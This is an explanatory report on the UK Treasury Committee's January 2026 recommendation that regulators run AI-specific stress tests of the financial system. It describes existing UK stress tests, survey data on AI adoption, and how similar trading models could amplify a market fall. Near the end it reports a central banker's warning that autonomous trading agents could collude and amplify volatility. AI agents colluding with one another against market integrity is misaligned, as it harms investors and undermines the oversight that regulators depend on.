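# The UK Treasury Committee's call for AI-specific stress tests of the financial system (January 2026)

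## The committee's report and the bodies it addressed

On 20 January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs in the UK House of Commons, published a report on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by banks, insurers and other financial firms. The committee concluded that the public bodies in charge of the UK's financial system were doing too little about the risks. One of its three recommendations was that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's main financial regulators, run "AI-specific" stress tests. A stress test estimates how firms or markets would fare in a severe but plausible event, such as a deep recession. The committee did not define an AI-specific stress test, but here the term means one in which AI causes the shock, carries it from firm to firm, or makes it worse.

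### Who can do what

The House of Commons has a select committee for each large government department. The Treasury Committee examines HM Treasury and the public bodies around it, including the Bank of England and the FCA. It can call witnesses, ask for documents and question the heads of those bodies in public, but it cannot change rules or order a regulator to do anything. By convention the government responds to a committee's report within about two months, and it may reject the recommendations. The committee therefore influences regulators mostly through the prospect of embarrassment, since officials who reject a recommendation have to explain why in writing and can expect to be asked about it again at their next appearance.

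The Bank of England ("the Bank") is the UK's central bank. It sets interest rates and has a legal duty to protect the stability of the financial system. Its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), oversees banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and the largest investment firms. The PRA focuses on whether a firm can absorb losses and keep running. It can make binding rules for those firms, demand information from them, make them hold more capital and fine them. Other parts of the Bank supervise the main payment systems and the clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and guarantee it.

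The Financial Policy Committee (FPC), a group of senior officials and outside experts, is also part of the Bank. It looks for systemic risk, the risk that trouble in one firm, market or service spreads until the financial system can no longer serve households and businesses. The FPC does not supervise firms itself. It can give the PRA and the FCA binding directions, but only over a short list of tools that Parliament has approved, mainly for bank capital and mortgage lending. On other matters, including AI, it makes recommendations, and the two regulators must either comply or explain why they will not. It can also make recommendations to HM Treasury.

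The FCA is a separate body funded by fees from the firms it regulates. Its job is to protect consumers, keep markets honest and promote competition. It oversees far more firms than the PRA does, tens of thousands in all, many of them small. It can license a firm, fine it or shut it out of the market. Neither regulator has general authority over the companies that build AI models or rent out computing power. The regulators' rules ordinarily affect those companies only indirectly, through the duties of the financial firms that buy from them.

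Ministers at HM Treasury, the finance ministry, propose the laws that decide what the regulators may regulate. They can also designate a supplier whose failure could threaten UK financial stability as a "critical third party", which brings it under the regulators' direct oversight. The ministry leaves supervision and stress testing to the Bank and the FCA. It also has an interest in the industry adopting AI quickly. Around the time of the committee's report, it appointed two "AI Champions", from Starling Bank and Lloyds Banking Group, to help steer adoption, according to the Reuters story *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* (Arab News, 2026).

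### The inquiry

The committee opened its inquiry on 3 February 2025 (Treasury Committee, *AI in financial services*, 2025). Its chair, the Labour MP Dame Meg Hillier, later explained in a newspaper article, *Financial services are not prepared for AI risks*, that the members wanted to know who was using AI, what for, and what protection existed if a fault in a system set off a wider failure. They received 84 written submissions and held four oral evidence sessions. In September 2025 the committee wrote to AI and cloud companies, and six had replied by early October.

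On 7 May 2025, the committee heard from financial trade bodies: UK Finance, which represents banks; the Association of British Insurers; and the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents firms in wholesale markets (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). On 24 June, it heard from three academics: Sandra Wachter of Oxford on technology and regulation, Galina Andreeva of Edinburgh on credit, and Neil Lawrence of Cambridge on machine learning (Treasury Committee, 2025).

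The regulators gave evidence to the committee on 15 October 2025. The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) for that day lists Jessica Rusu and David Geale of the FCA; Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC; and Tom Mutton, the Bank's director of central bank digital currency. Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, defended the existing rules. City AM's *UK financial system exposed to 'serious harm' from AI risks* quotes her as saying they gave the FCA "enough regulatory bite that we don't need to write new rules for AI". Over the following month the committee exchanged two rounds of letters with the Economic Secretary, the Treasury minister responsible for financial services.

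### The conclusion and the three recommendations

*Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) is the Treasury Committee's fifteenth report, numbered HC 684. It lists three risks to financial stability: trading systems that all react in the same way, dependence on a few American technology suppliers, and cyber-attacks that AI makes easier. The overall conclusion and the recommendations are in paragraphs 21 to 24.

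The committee concluded that by taking a "wait and see" approach to AI, the Bank, the FCA and HM Treasury "are exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm". It put no figure on how large or likely that harm might be. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) told Hillier that the Bank did not agree with the committee's description.

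The recommendation to the FCA is the most detailed of the three. The committee said the FCA should publish guidance for firms by the end of 2026 on how existing consumer-protection rules apply when they use AI. Under UK rules, named senior managers are personally accountable for the parts of a firm they run, and the committee also wanted the FCA to specify in the guidance how well these managers must understand an AI system before they can vouch for it.

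The committee also said that HM Treasury should, by the end of 2026, designate the AI and cloud providers on which the financial sector depends as critical third parties. Parliament had already given ministers the power to do this, but they had not used it when the report came out. They have since designated four companies, which supply cloud services.

The committee said in a single sentence that the Bank and the FCA must run AI-specific stress tests, so that firms are better prepared for a market shock set off by AI. It gave no deadline, scenario or method. On 1 January 2027, anyone can check whether the FCA's guidance exists and whether HM Treasury has designated a supplier, but there is no equivalent check for the stress tests. If the regulators added a paragraph about AI to a test they already planned to run, they could say they had complied, and the committee's wording would give no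 way to tell whether they were right.

People close to the report described the tests differently. The Reuters story in Arab News describes them as preparing firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems. Hillier, writing as chair, said it was critical to learn whether firms could withstand "a widespread AI outage". An outage test would check whether a bank can still make payments and answer its customers when its AI stops working. In a market shock, the AI may be working as intended, with many systems selling the same asset at once. A test of one would reveal little about the other, so a regulator would have to choose between them or run both.

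### The finding and the chair's remark

Much of the coverage led with a press statement by the committee's chair, Hillier, that was stronger than the committee's agreed conclusion. Referring to the evidence she had seen, Hillier said of the chance of a serious failure involving AI, "I do not feel confident that our financial system is prepared." Those words do not appear in the conclusion.

Arab News reported the committee's findings first, then separately presented the remarks of its chair, Hillier, as a statement. City AM's story treated Hillier's remark as a restatement of the committee's finding, and its headline described the UK financial system as exposed to "serious harm", omitting the word "potentially". Financial Reporter's headline, *Financial services exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*, omitted it too. Hillier contributed to the confusion by writing in an article that the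 report had concluded the right guardrails were not in place, then expressing a personal lack of confidence in the next sentence.

The two claims need different evidence. The committee could judge from testimony and letters whether the authorities had been too passive, and it did. Whether the financial system would come through a major AI incident depends on how thousands of firms would behave under strain, which the committee had not tested. The inability to answer that question is a large part of the case for running a test. Hillier's doubt is therefore reasonable, but it is not a finding. A reader who took from the headlines that MPs had found the system unprepared was slightly misinformed, because the committee's argument was that the authorities had not done enough to find out whether it was prepared.

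### What counts as AI, and how much of it there is

The term "AI" covers several technologies that carry different risks. The oldest in finance is machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data and uses them to assess new cases, such as whether a card payment looks fraudulent or how likely a borrower is to default. Generative AI produces text, computer code or images. It usually uses a foundation model, a very large model that a developer trains on broad data and users can adapt to many tasks. An AI agent, often built on a generative model, carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as placing trades or making payments. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* explains that the regulators' latest survey covered all of these technologies.

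The committee's evidence on adoption came from the survey before that one. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), produced jointly with the FCA, found that 75% of firms were using AI and another 10% planned to within three years. Press reports and Hillier's article applied this finding to UK financial firms in general, but it covers only the firms that answered. Linklaters' *AI in financial services survey results shine light on third party risks* puts their number at 118, mostly UK banks, with insurers, international banks and some asset managers. A broader government survey from early 2025 found much lower adoption. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* reports that 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, against 16% across the whole economy, and that large firms were more than twice as likely to have done so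 as small ones. The higher figure is probably more useful for assessing systemic risk, because the banks that answered the regulators hold a great deal of the country's money.

The Bank of England published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), again a joint survey with the FCA, on 26 October, nine months after the committee reported. The 2026 figures below come from the survey as reported in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) and Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

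| | 2024 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that answered | 118 | 196, of which 105 completed the full version |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Uses or systems that firms rate as highly material | 16% | about 7% |
| Newer kinds of model | Foundation models: 17% of uses | Generative AI: 56% of systems |
| Highest level of autonomy | 2% of uses take decisions fully on their own | 2% of firms have broadly autonomous agents |

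The rise from 75% to 86% may well be real, but its size is uncertain. The regulators cautioned against comparing the figures directly because the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed. Answering was also voluntary, and a firm with nothing to report has less reason to respond.

"Materiality" is a firm's own rating of how much a system matters to it. In the 2024 survey, firms rated 62% of their uses as low, which, as The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* explains, can mean that a use affects only a limited number of customers. The highly material share fell from 16% to about 7%, partly because the total number of systems grew. Wraight notes that the number of highly material systems rose, so the total must have more than doubled, and most of the added systems must be minor. Many seem to be back-office tools, since operations and IT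 account for about 31% of systems, up from around 22%, and no other area exceeds 11%. More firms also answered in 2026, so the figures do not show whether the typical firm now uses AI for more of its important work.

AI use is also uneven. Almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer systems, while the ten heaviest users accounted for 43% of the total. A sector-wide average therefore describes few firms accurately, and regulators could learn a good deal about AI in UK finance by closely examining a small number of firms.

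The autonomy of these systems bears most directly on the case for a stress test. In 2024, 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making. The Stack reports that 24% of those were semi-autonomous, meaning the system could take a range of decisions alone but needed a person for critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. The 2026 survey instead measured firms' use of agents. Of the 105 firms that completed the full version, 80% had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within a year. The same share used agents to support human decisions, while 46% had agents that act within fixed rules and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. About two firms, or 2%, used broadly autonomous agents, which start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time. This 2% is not comparable with the 2024 figure, which is a share of uses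 rather than firms.

Firms most commonly use AI agents for office productivity and writing code. Agents communicate automatically with customers at 16% of firms, rising to 34% including planned use. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year. The headline of Jakubowski (2026), *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, emphasises this restraint.

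On these figures, a crash in late 2026 could not involve AI agents trading on their own account at most UK firms. The figures don't rule out the committee's concern, however, because older machine-learning programs can trade or set prices without being agents in the survey's sense. A count of firms also gives a bank with a vast trading book the same weight as a small insurer, so even a few adopters could matter if they had large trading books.

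Firms also have gaps in their knowledge of their own AI systems. In 2024, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used. Two years later, 94% of the firms in the full survey had a firm-wide AI policy or set of standards, but only around half reported monitoring their systems continuously, and about the same share reviewed them periodically. A stress test depends on firms telling the regulator how they would respond to the scenario, and a firm that does not monitor its AI would have to guess at any part of the response that the AI handles.

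## What the UK's financial stress tests covered before the report

A stress test begins with a scenario, a series of bad events that a regulator invents and describes in enough detail for firms to calculate the effects. The regulator chooses which firms take part and tells them what to estimate, such as their losses, the trades they would make or the time they would need to restore a service. It then compares their answers with a limit on acceptable damage. A bad result can lead to anything from a letter of advice to an order to raise money from shareholders.

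By January 2026 the UK authorities had several stress tests, which differed in almost every respect. A bank could pass a test of its loan losses and still be unable to make payments after a cyber-attack. The case for an AI-specific test rests on what the existing tests left out.

### Bank capital

The Bank's best-known stress test checks whether the largest UK banks and building societies would have enough capital to keep lending through a scenario several years long, usually a deep recession with high unemployment and falling house prices. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders. The bank never has to repay it, so losses come out of capital before they reach depositors. Regulators measure capital against the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more.

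A hypothetical bank has £100 billion of loans and other assets, funded by £94 billion borrowed from depositors and investors and £6 billion of capital. Most of its loans are fairly safe mortgages, so risk weighting reduces the £100 billion to £40 billion. In the scenario, the bank loses £3 billion on loans and trades but earns £1 billion from the rest of its business, so its capital falls by £2 billion. The risk-weighted total rises to £44 billion because the remaining borrowers have become more likely to default. In a harsher version of the scenario, the bank loses £4 billion.

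| | Before | After the scenario | After the harsher version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | £6bn | £4bn | £3bn |
| Risk-weighted assets | £40bn | £44bn | £44bn |
| Capital ratio | 15% | 9.1% | 6.8% |

If the pass mark were 7%, this bank would pass the scenario but fail the harsher version. The PRA could then make it raise new capital or hold back dividends until the ratio recovered.

The cause of a loss hardly matters in these tests. If several banks' AI models had approved the same kind of unreliable borrower, the result would be loan losses, which a bank with ample capital would absorb like any others. The tests are weaker where banks supply the loss estimates from their own models, as they do for many of the estimates. A bank with a faulty model could make bad loans and also underestimate, in the test, how much it would lose on them.

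### The system-wide exercise of 2023 to 2024

The capital test shows how each bank would fare, but little about how one firm's sensible response to a shock hurts another firm. In June 2023 the Bank launched a different kind of exercise, the system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Finds Non-Bank Financial Firms Pose Wider Risks* (2024) contrasts it with typical stress tests, which look at individual firms' balance sheets. According to the final report by the Bank of England (2024), no authority anywhere had run such an exercise before. (The Bank also ran a separate stress test of clearing houses in 2024, as A&O Shearman's *Bank of England System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Exercise* (2024) records.)

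About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. They accounted for over 60% of 2023 trading in gilts (UK government bonds). The Bank asked them to imagine a sudden geopolitical crisis and its effects over ten working days. In the scenario, gilt yields, which rise when gilt prices fall, went up by 1.15 percentage points. The extra interest that investors demand to lend sterling to sound companies rather than to the government rose by 1.3 points. Both rises were close to the worst on record, and the Bank assumed they would happen together. It also assumed that a mid-sized hedge fund would default and that rating agencies would downgrade several countries, including the UK.

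In round one, funds, insurers and pension schemes modelled the damage day by day and told the Bank what they would do and why. Banks reported how much they would lend and which assets they would buy. The Bank scaled the answers up to the whole market and looked for plans that could not all work together. In round two, it gave the firms a scenario that their combined actions had made worse and asked whether they would act differently.

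The amplification worked through a chain of demands for cash. Many investors had borrowed to hold gilts or had signed contracts tied to interest rates. When prices moved against them, the other side could demand "margin", a payment or pledge of assets that covers the loss so far. The largest demands, £92 billion in all, fell on insurers, pension schemes and liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which pension schemes use to match their assets to the pensions they have promised. Most of these investors could pledge gilts instead of cash, but this ran down the LDI funds' reserves, and the funds asked pension schemes for an estimated £16.5 billion to rebuild them. To pay, the schemes sold assets or withdrew money from investment funds, which then had to sell assets too. In most cases the LDI managers sold particular assets under instructions agreed in advance, whatever the price.

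The sterling corporate bond market could not absorb all the sales. Banks usually buy bonds from investors who need to sell quickly and hold them until other buyers appear, but they were willing to hold only about £4 billion, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. About £3 billion of sell orders went unfilled. When the Bank lowered prices further in round two, about £2 billion still went unfilled.

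The gilt market kept functioning, but only narrowly. Insurers, pension schemes and funds sold about £4.7 billion of gilts, far less than the £38 billion that LDI and pension funds sold in the first three weeks of the 2022 gilt crisis. Even so, the sales used up 70% of what banks were willing to hold before demanding better terms. Another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest.

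The Bank also found that firms were poor at predicting one another. More than half of the fund managers counted on being able to borrow more through repo, a short-term loan secured on bonds. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. Firms that deal directly with clearing houses overestimated one type of margin call, and their median estimate was nine times the clearing houses' own. In *The SWES*, a speech for the Bank, Foulger (2024) concluded that choices that are rational for each firm can combine into a risk for the system. This can happen without AI, since firms with similar risk models and pre-agreed selling instructions already tend to act alike.

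The exercise informed policy and did not pass or fail individual firms. For example, the Pensions Regulator planned to look for ways to reduce how much pension schemes amplify shocks. Shortly before the committee reported, the Bank began a second exercise of this type, on private markets.

The exercise's results dated quickly because the Bank used firms' positions on 31 October 2023. Hedge funds were then net lenders of cash in the gilt repo market, but a year later they were net borrowers of around £50 billion. The Bank estimated that a similar shock in October 2024, combined with a 10% cut in repo lending to hedge funds, could have added up to £5 billion of gilt sales, more than doubling the total. Because positions can change this much in a year of ordinary trading, such an exercise would need to be repeated often to keep up with firms' use of AI.

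The Bank also left out the detail of very fast trading to keep the exercise manageable. Firms described their actions day by day, so a crash that began and ended within an hour would not have shown up. Non-bank trading firms, many of which trade by algorithm, did not take part, although they were among about 20 firms that the Bank consulted separately.

### The 2024 cyber stress test

The Bank's cyber stress tests concern services rather than losses. The Bank invites firms based on how much they contribute to the system's vital functions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's account of the 2022 test. Two of the Bank's executive directors reported the latest results in a letter to firms dated 9 July 2025, *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (Mackinnon and Benjamin, 2025).

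Participation was voluntary. The scenario was an attack that corrupted the data used in settlement, the exchange of money and securities that completes a trade. Firms worked through three versions: a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and one that lasted longer. Some banks played the providers of the disrupted service, while insurers, building societies and other banks played its customers. The firms supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops.

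The measure of acceptable damage was the FPC's "impact tolerance", under which firms should be able to complete a payment by the end of the day it is due. Mackinnon and Benjamin found that participants were good at modelling the scenario and planning their recovery, but most did not have a mature understanding of the tolerance or of how their own decisions could spread instability.

Some firms, for example, chose to process no transactions during the disruption. They feared that reconciling records afterwards would otherwise be harder, or believed that FCA rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from prioritising some payments over others. But the FCA said that a firm was more likely to break those rules by rigidly processing payments in the order they arrived, without regard to the wider effects.

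Disconnection posed a similar problem, because a firm that cuts its link to an infected system protects itself and others but loses any workaround that depends on the link. Firms accepted that getting outside assurance that reconnecting was safe could take longer than the tolerance allows. They would also need ready cash, because customers whose trades had not settled would be short of money they had expected. The firms providing the service could lend to those customers for a time, but did not know enough about their finances to say whether they could keep lending. Capital, the subject of the Bank's best-known test, would not help with any of these problems.

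At the Treasury Committee's October 2025 hearing, Jonathan Hall of the FPC described this kind of test differently. Discussing the financial sector's reliance on a few suppliers of cloud services, models and data, he said, according to the transcript, that the Bank's cyber and operational test "assumes that one of these things goes down" and examines how firms would recover. That does not match the 2024 test. Mackinnon and Benjamin describe corrupted settlement data, and no cloud or AI company fails in any of the three versions. Disruption at a hard-to-replace supplier appears only in an annex, as one example of what firms might plan for. An MP who relied on Hall's account could therefore have wrongly believed that the Bank had recently tested a supplier outage. Hall also said the tests show firms where the choice that suits them is bad for the system, which does match the letter.

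### Simulated attacks on individual firms

In CBEST, which the UK authorities have run since 2014, testers carry out an attack, whereas in the cyber stress test firms reason about one. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) describes CBEST as "threat-led" penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a firm using intelligence about the attackers it is likely to face. Regulation Tomorrow's *2024 CBEST thematic findings* (2024) notes that they work on the firm's live systems rather than on a copy. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts this with the American preference for tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary attack.

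The firm has to fix the weaknesses the testers found. Each year the authorities also publish the problems that several firms had in common. In 2025 they again reported "gaps in firms' foundational cyber defenses".

Because CBEST imitates real attackers, it can in principle cover AI-assisted attacks without any change to its design. Once criminals use AI to find weaknesses, testers can do the same. But each test covers only one organisation, so it provides little information about what would happen if the same attack succeeded at ten banks in a week.

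### Rules for trading algorithms

The FCA relied on existing rules for trading systems. Firms that trade by algorithm must follow technical standards called RTS 6, which apply to any program that sets the price, timing or size of orders with little or no human involvement. The standards therefore cover AI trading systems, although they do not single out AI.

Under RTS 6, a firm must test an algorithm outside the live market before using it, limit the price and size of its orders, and monitor its trading in real time. It must also have a kill switch to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Every year it must assess its own compliance, which includes a stress test to check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

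This annual test checks capacity, so a firm can pass it with an algorithm that, under heavy load, makes the same disastrous trades as every other firm's. The kill switch stops new damage from one faulty system but does not undo the trades it has already made, and if many firms used it at once, withdrawing their orders, other investors would have few left to trade with. Hall told the committee that off switches help when a model has a hidden flaw. He thought a model that became successful enough to dominate a market would be a harder problem, because regulators would then have to watch the market as a whole.

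Compliance was also uneven. In August 2025 the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reported on a sample of principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and supply much of the buying and selling in the busiest markets. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the sample had ten firms, and the FCA had already reviewed algorithmic trading in 2018 and written to such firms' chief executives in 2023.

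A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025) reports that governance had improved since the earlier work, but that some policies were out of date. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* lists weaknesses in testing, the release of new algorithms and surveillance for market abuse. The FCA required formal assurances of improvement from two of the ten firms, according to its reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). If some specialists in automated trading did not test conventional algorithms adequately, the FCA had little reason to assume that firms would test AI ones properly without pressure.

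### The committee's claim of a gap

According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), the committee said that neither the Bank nor the FCA ran AI-specific cyber or market stress tests. The regulators' statements support this. When an MP asked about contingency planning for an AI-driven crash, Hall cited the system-wide exercise but added, "It was not on AI". Mackinnon and Benjamin do not mention AI in their letter on the cyber test. In April 2026, Breeden told the committee that the Bank was still "working to incorporate AI scenarios" into its cyber and operational testing.

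The one partial exception was a pair of severe scenarios in which attackers use new AI technology. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a body of firms and authorities that the Bank co-chairs, wrote them in a document dated October 2025, three months before the committee reported. Firms could use the scenarios in their own tests, but no regulator set them as a common exercise or collected the results. The FCA's "AI live testing" scheme lets firms try out their own products, such as a customer chatbot, under FCA oversight. It is not a stress test because it doesn't simulate a shock to the financial system.

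The claim is accurate, but the existing tests were still partly relevant to AI, especially on cyber-attacks. Practice at restoring corrupted records helps a bank recover whether or not the attacker used AI to get in. However, AI could change how many firms an attacker hits at once, and the 2024 scenario covered only problems in settlement.

The tests covered supplier failure less well. Firms in the cyber test learned something about workarounds and coordinating with one another, which would help in an outage. But a workaround may run on the same cloud service as the system it replaces, and only a scenario in which many firms lose that service at once would test how many backups would fail with it.

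The tests only partly covered a fall in the value of AI companies. The system-wide exercise included a drop in share prices, but it was smaller than the worst ten-day fall in the historical data because the Bank had focused the scenario on bonds and interest rates.

The widest gap in the tests was in automated trading. The Bank's system-wide exercise included many firms, but it slowed events down to days and asked managers how their firms would act. Managers had already badly misjudged each other's behaviour without AI, and they may be no better at predicting a trading model that has never operated in such conditions. The FCA examined the fast automated traders, but it reviewed each firm's controls separately. Neither regulator had tested these firms' algorithms together in a simulated falling market to see whether one firm's sales would trigger another's.

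## Trading systems that react in the same way

One firm's sales can trigger another's without contact between them, because both watch the same price. A fund that sells a large holding pushes the price down, which causes a loss for every other holder of the asset. Some of those holders have rules that require them to sell after a loss of a certain size. Economists use the term herding for many market participants making the same trades at the same time. The committee feared that AI would make herding worse.

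### How a fall feeds on itself

The risk starts to build well before any shock, as firms come to hold similar positions. Two funds may use the same foundation model, or different models trained on the same price history and supplied with the same news feeds. Even unrelated models can produce the same holdings if their owners set the same objective, such as the highest return within a fixed limit on losses. Shared technology is the main concern behind *Project Logos* (2026), a research project that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is running with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Its premise is that market decisions could become more alike if much of the financial sector relies on the same AI.

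An event such as a default or an unexpected inflation figure can affect all the models at once. Because similar models with similar inputs produce similar outputs, many firms then try to sell within the same few minutes. Buyers can absorb only a limited amount, as the Bank's first system-wide exercise showed for corporate bonds, so the price falls further than the news alone would justify.

That extra fall pushes some funds past their loss limits, forces others to raise cash for margin, and triggers sales by models that sell when prices fall. A second wave of selling follows, and perhaps a third, until the sellers run out or someone decides that the price is low enough to buy. A market therefore needs participants who disagree, especially when prices are falling.

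Similar trading strategies can disrupt markets without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes hedge funds that borrow heavily and pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets. The Bank's market contacts suggested that selling by such funds had helped to push up French bond yields. The disturbance had little effect on gilts, and the Bank does not attribute it to AI.

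AI could reduce herding or make it worse. A firm earns little from a trade that everyone else is making, which gives it a reason to build a model unlike its competitors'. But that reason is strongest in ordinary times, and much of the damage from similar models comes in a crash and falls partly on other people. A firm that considers only its own profits will therefore tend to do too little to make its model different. AI also acts faster than an investment committee, so the authorities would have less time to step in.

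### An illustration with ten funds

A hypothetical market shows why similar systems can look safe. Ten funds hold the same asset. Each fund sells once the price has fallen by its limit, and each sale lowers the price by a further 0.5 percentage points. Nobody buys as the price falls. In a mixed version of this market, the funds' limits are 1%, 3%, 5% and so on up to 19%. In a uniform version, every limit is 10%, which is the average in the mixed version.

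| Initial shock | Mixed market: funds that sell | Mixed market: final fall | Uniform market: funds that sell | Uniform market: final fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4 | 8.0% | 0 | 6% |
| 9.9% | 6 | 12.9% | 0 | 9.9% |
| 10% | 7 | 13.5% | 10 | 15% |

After a 6% shock in the mixed market, the funds with limits of 1%, 3% and 5% sell at once. Their sales take the fall to 7.5%, so the fund with a 7% limit sells too, and the fall reaches 8.0%. The next limit is 9%, so the selling stops. In the uniform market, no fund sells and the fall stays at 6%.

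In the uniform market, no fund sells after a shock of up to 9.9%, but all ten sell at 10%. Raising the shock from 9.9% to 10% adds 5.1 percentage points to the final fall in the uniform market, compared with 0.6 points in the mixed one.

For any shock from 1% to just under 10%, the mixed market falls further than the uniform one. Someone with years of data on shocks of that size would conclude that the uniform market was safer, and would be badly wrong about the next large shock. A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence that a market full of similar AI systems is stable, and stress tests have to use shocks larger than those the systems have already come through.

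Variety does not protect the mixed market from a shock of 14.5% or more, which makes all ten funds sell in both markets. Variety also fails if each sale moves the price too much. If buyers are scarce and each sale lowers the price by 2 points instead of 0.5, a shock of just 1% makes the first fund in the mixed market sell. That sale takes the fall to 3%, which makes the second fund sell, and so on until all ten have sold and the price has fallen by 21%. A regulator would therefore need to know how far sales move the price as well as how alike the trading systems are.

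Real funds do not have a single limit. A regulator can ask for the rules that make an ordinary program sell, but a machine-learning system may have no such written rules. Its response to a falling price comes from its training, and its owner may learn the effective limit only by running the system through a real or simulated fall.

### Hall's two dangers

According to the Treasury Committee transcript, Jonathan Hall of the FPC told MPs in October 2025 that he expected the newest technology to arrive first in quantitative and high-frequency market making, where firms use computers to quote prices at which they will buy and sell. He said this was already happening but was at a very early stage. In an earlier speech in Exeter, *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) explored two ways in which firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability.

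One danger Hall described to the committee arises if AI trading succeeds. Firms with very good models estimate the fair value of assets better than their rivals and make money from the difference. They gain market share, while their rivals lose money and stop trading. Prices become more accurate, but one kind of model comes to dominate the market. Hall said this efficiency eventually brings "a brittleness".

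He drew a comparison with Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. The fund looked for pairs of similar bonds whose prices had drifted apart and bet that the gap would close. Each bet earned little, so LTCM borrowed more than $20 for every dollar of its own, and other firms copied its trades. After the Asian financial crisis and Russia's default, gaps that were expected to close widened instead, and everyone with the same bets needed to exit them. In September 1998, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a rescue in which 14 banks and brokers put in about $3.6 billion.

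In Hall's view, LTCM's model was still right, but the fund had taken far too much risk to survive a period when prices moved away from fair value. The comparison therefore depends on borrowing as well as on similar models. Funds that use the same AI can wait for prices to recover if they have borrowed nothing, but may have to sell within days if they are heavily indebted. Regulators already collect data on borrowing but know much less about how similar firms' models are. Hall said that the diversity of the financial system was "quite hard for us to monitor".

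Hall also mentioned flash crashes, in which everyone tries to leave a market at once. On 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell sharply within minutes and regained most of the loss within about half an hour. Hall said such events had not been systemic, but asked MPs to imagine one on a much larger scale. Duration probably matters as much as scale. Few firms have to find extra cash if prices recover within the hour, but a fall that lasts until the next round of margin calls can force firms that had no part in the original crash to sell.

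The other danger is a model with a flaw that does not show until conditions change. Hall linked this to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had bundled American mortgages into securities and assumed that borrowers in different parts of the country would not all default together. The securities earned high credit ratings on that basis, but borrowers across the US got into trouble at the same time. Hall said the firms that lost the most had not realised how much depended on the assumption. An AI model could likewise contain a parameter that hardly matters in a normal market but determines how the model behaves in an unusual one.

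He suggested looking for such weaknesses with adversarial tests, in which one AI system searches for conditions that make another fail. He added that firms' exposure of this kind was still tiny.

The two dangers could combine. Firms are most likely to copy a model that has performed well, and they will copy any hidden flaw along with it. One firm's mistake would then spread to the whole market. A regulator who checked each firm separately might miss the problem, because each firm could appear well run and have excellent results.

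Chris Coghlan, an MP on the committee, asked whether anything could be done, since competition would push markets in this direction anyway. Hall replied that the FPC tries to make the financial system resilient enough to take such a shock without a disaster like that of 2008. He said his scenarios were to some extent "a thought experiment" and that the FPC saw no systemic risk from the AI already in use. A year later his concerns had widened. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that he said autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the presence of firms ready to buy and sell.

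### Evidence that AI may herd less than people

Some of the best evidence on herding suggests that the committee's fear of AI trading systems reacting in the same way may be misplaced. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, repeated classic herding experiments but replaced the human participants with large language models, the type of foundation model behind most chatbots.

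In a typical experiment of this kind, participants take turns trading an asset whose true value they do not know. Each has a private clue about the value, which may be wrong, and can see what earlier participants did. Participants herd when they ignore their own clues and follow the others. If everyone does this from some point on, the result is an "information cascade", in which later trades add no new information and an early mistake can persist.

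*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) compares the language models with the financial professionals in one of the original experiments. The models followed their own clue 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades appeared in 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and roughly 20% of the professionals'. Hansen and Lee concluded that wider use of AI investment advice could reduce the number of price bubbles caused by people following the crowd.

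This result is only partly reassuring. When Hansen and Lee explicitly guided the models to maximise profit, the models could be led to herd "optimally", that is, to follow others when doing so was the rational choice. A trading firm would presumably give its AI that kind of instruction, so this version of the experiment may be closer to commercial use. In other versions, the models showed some human biases.

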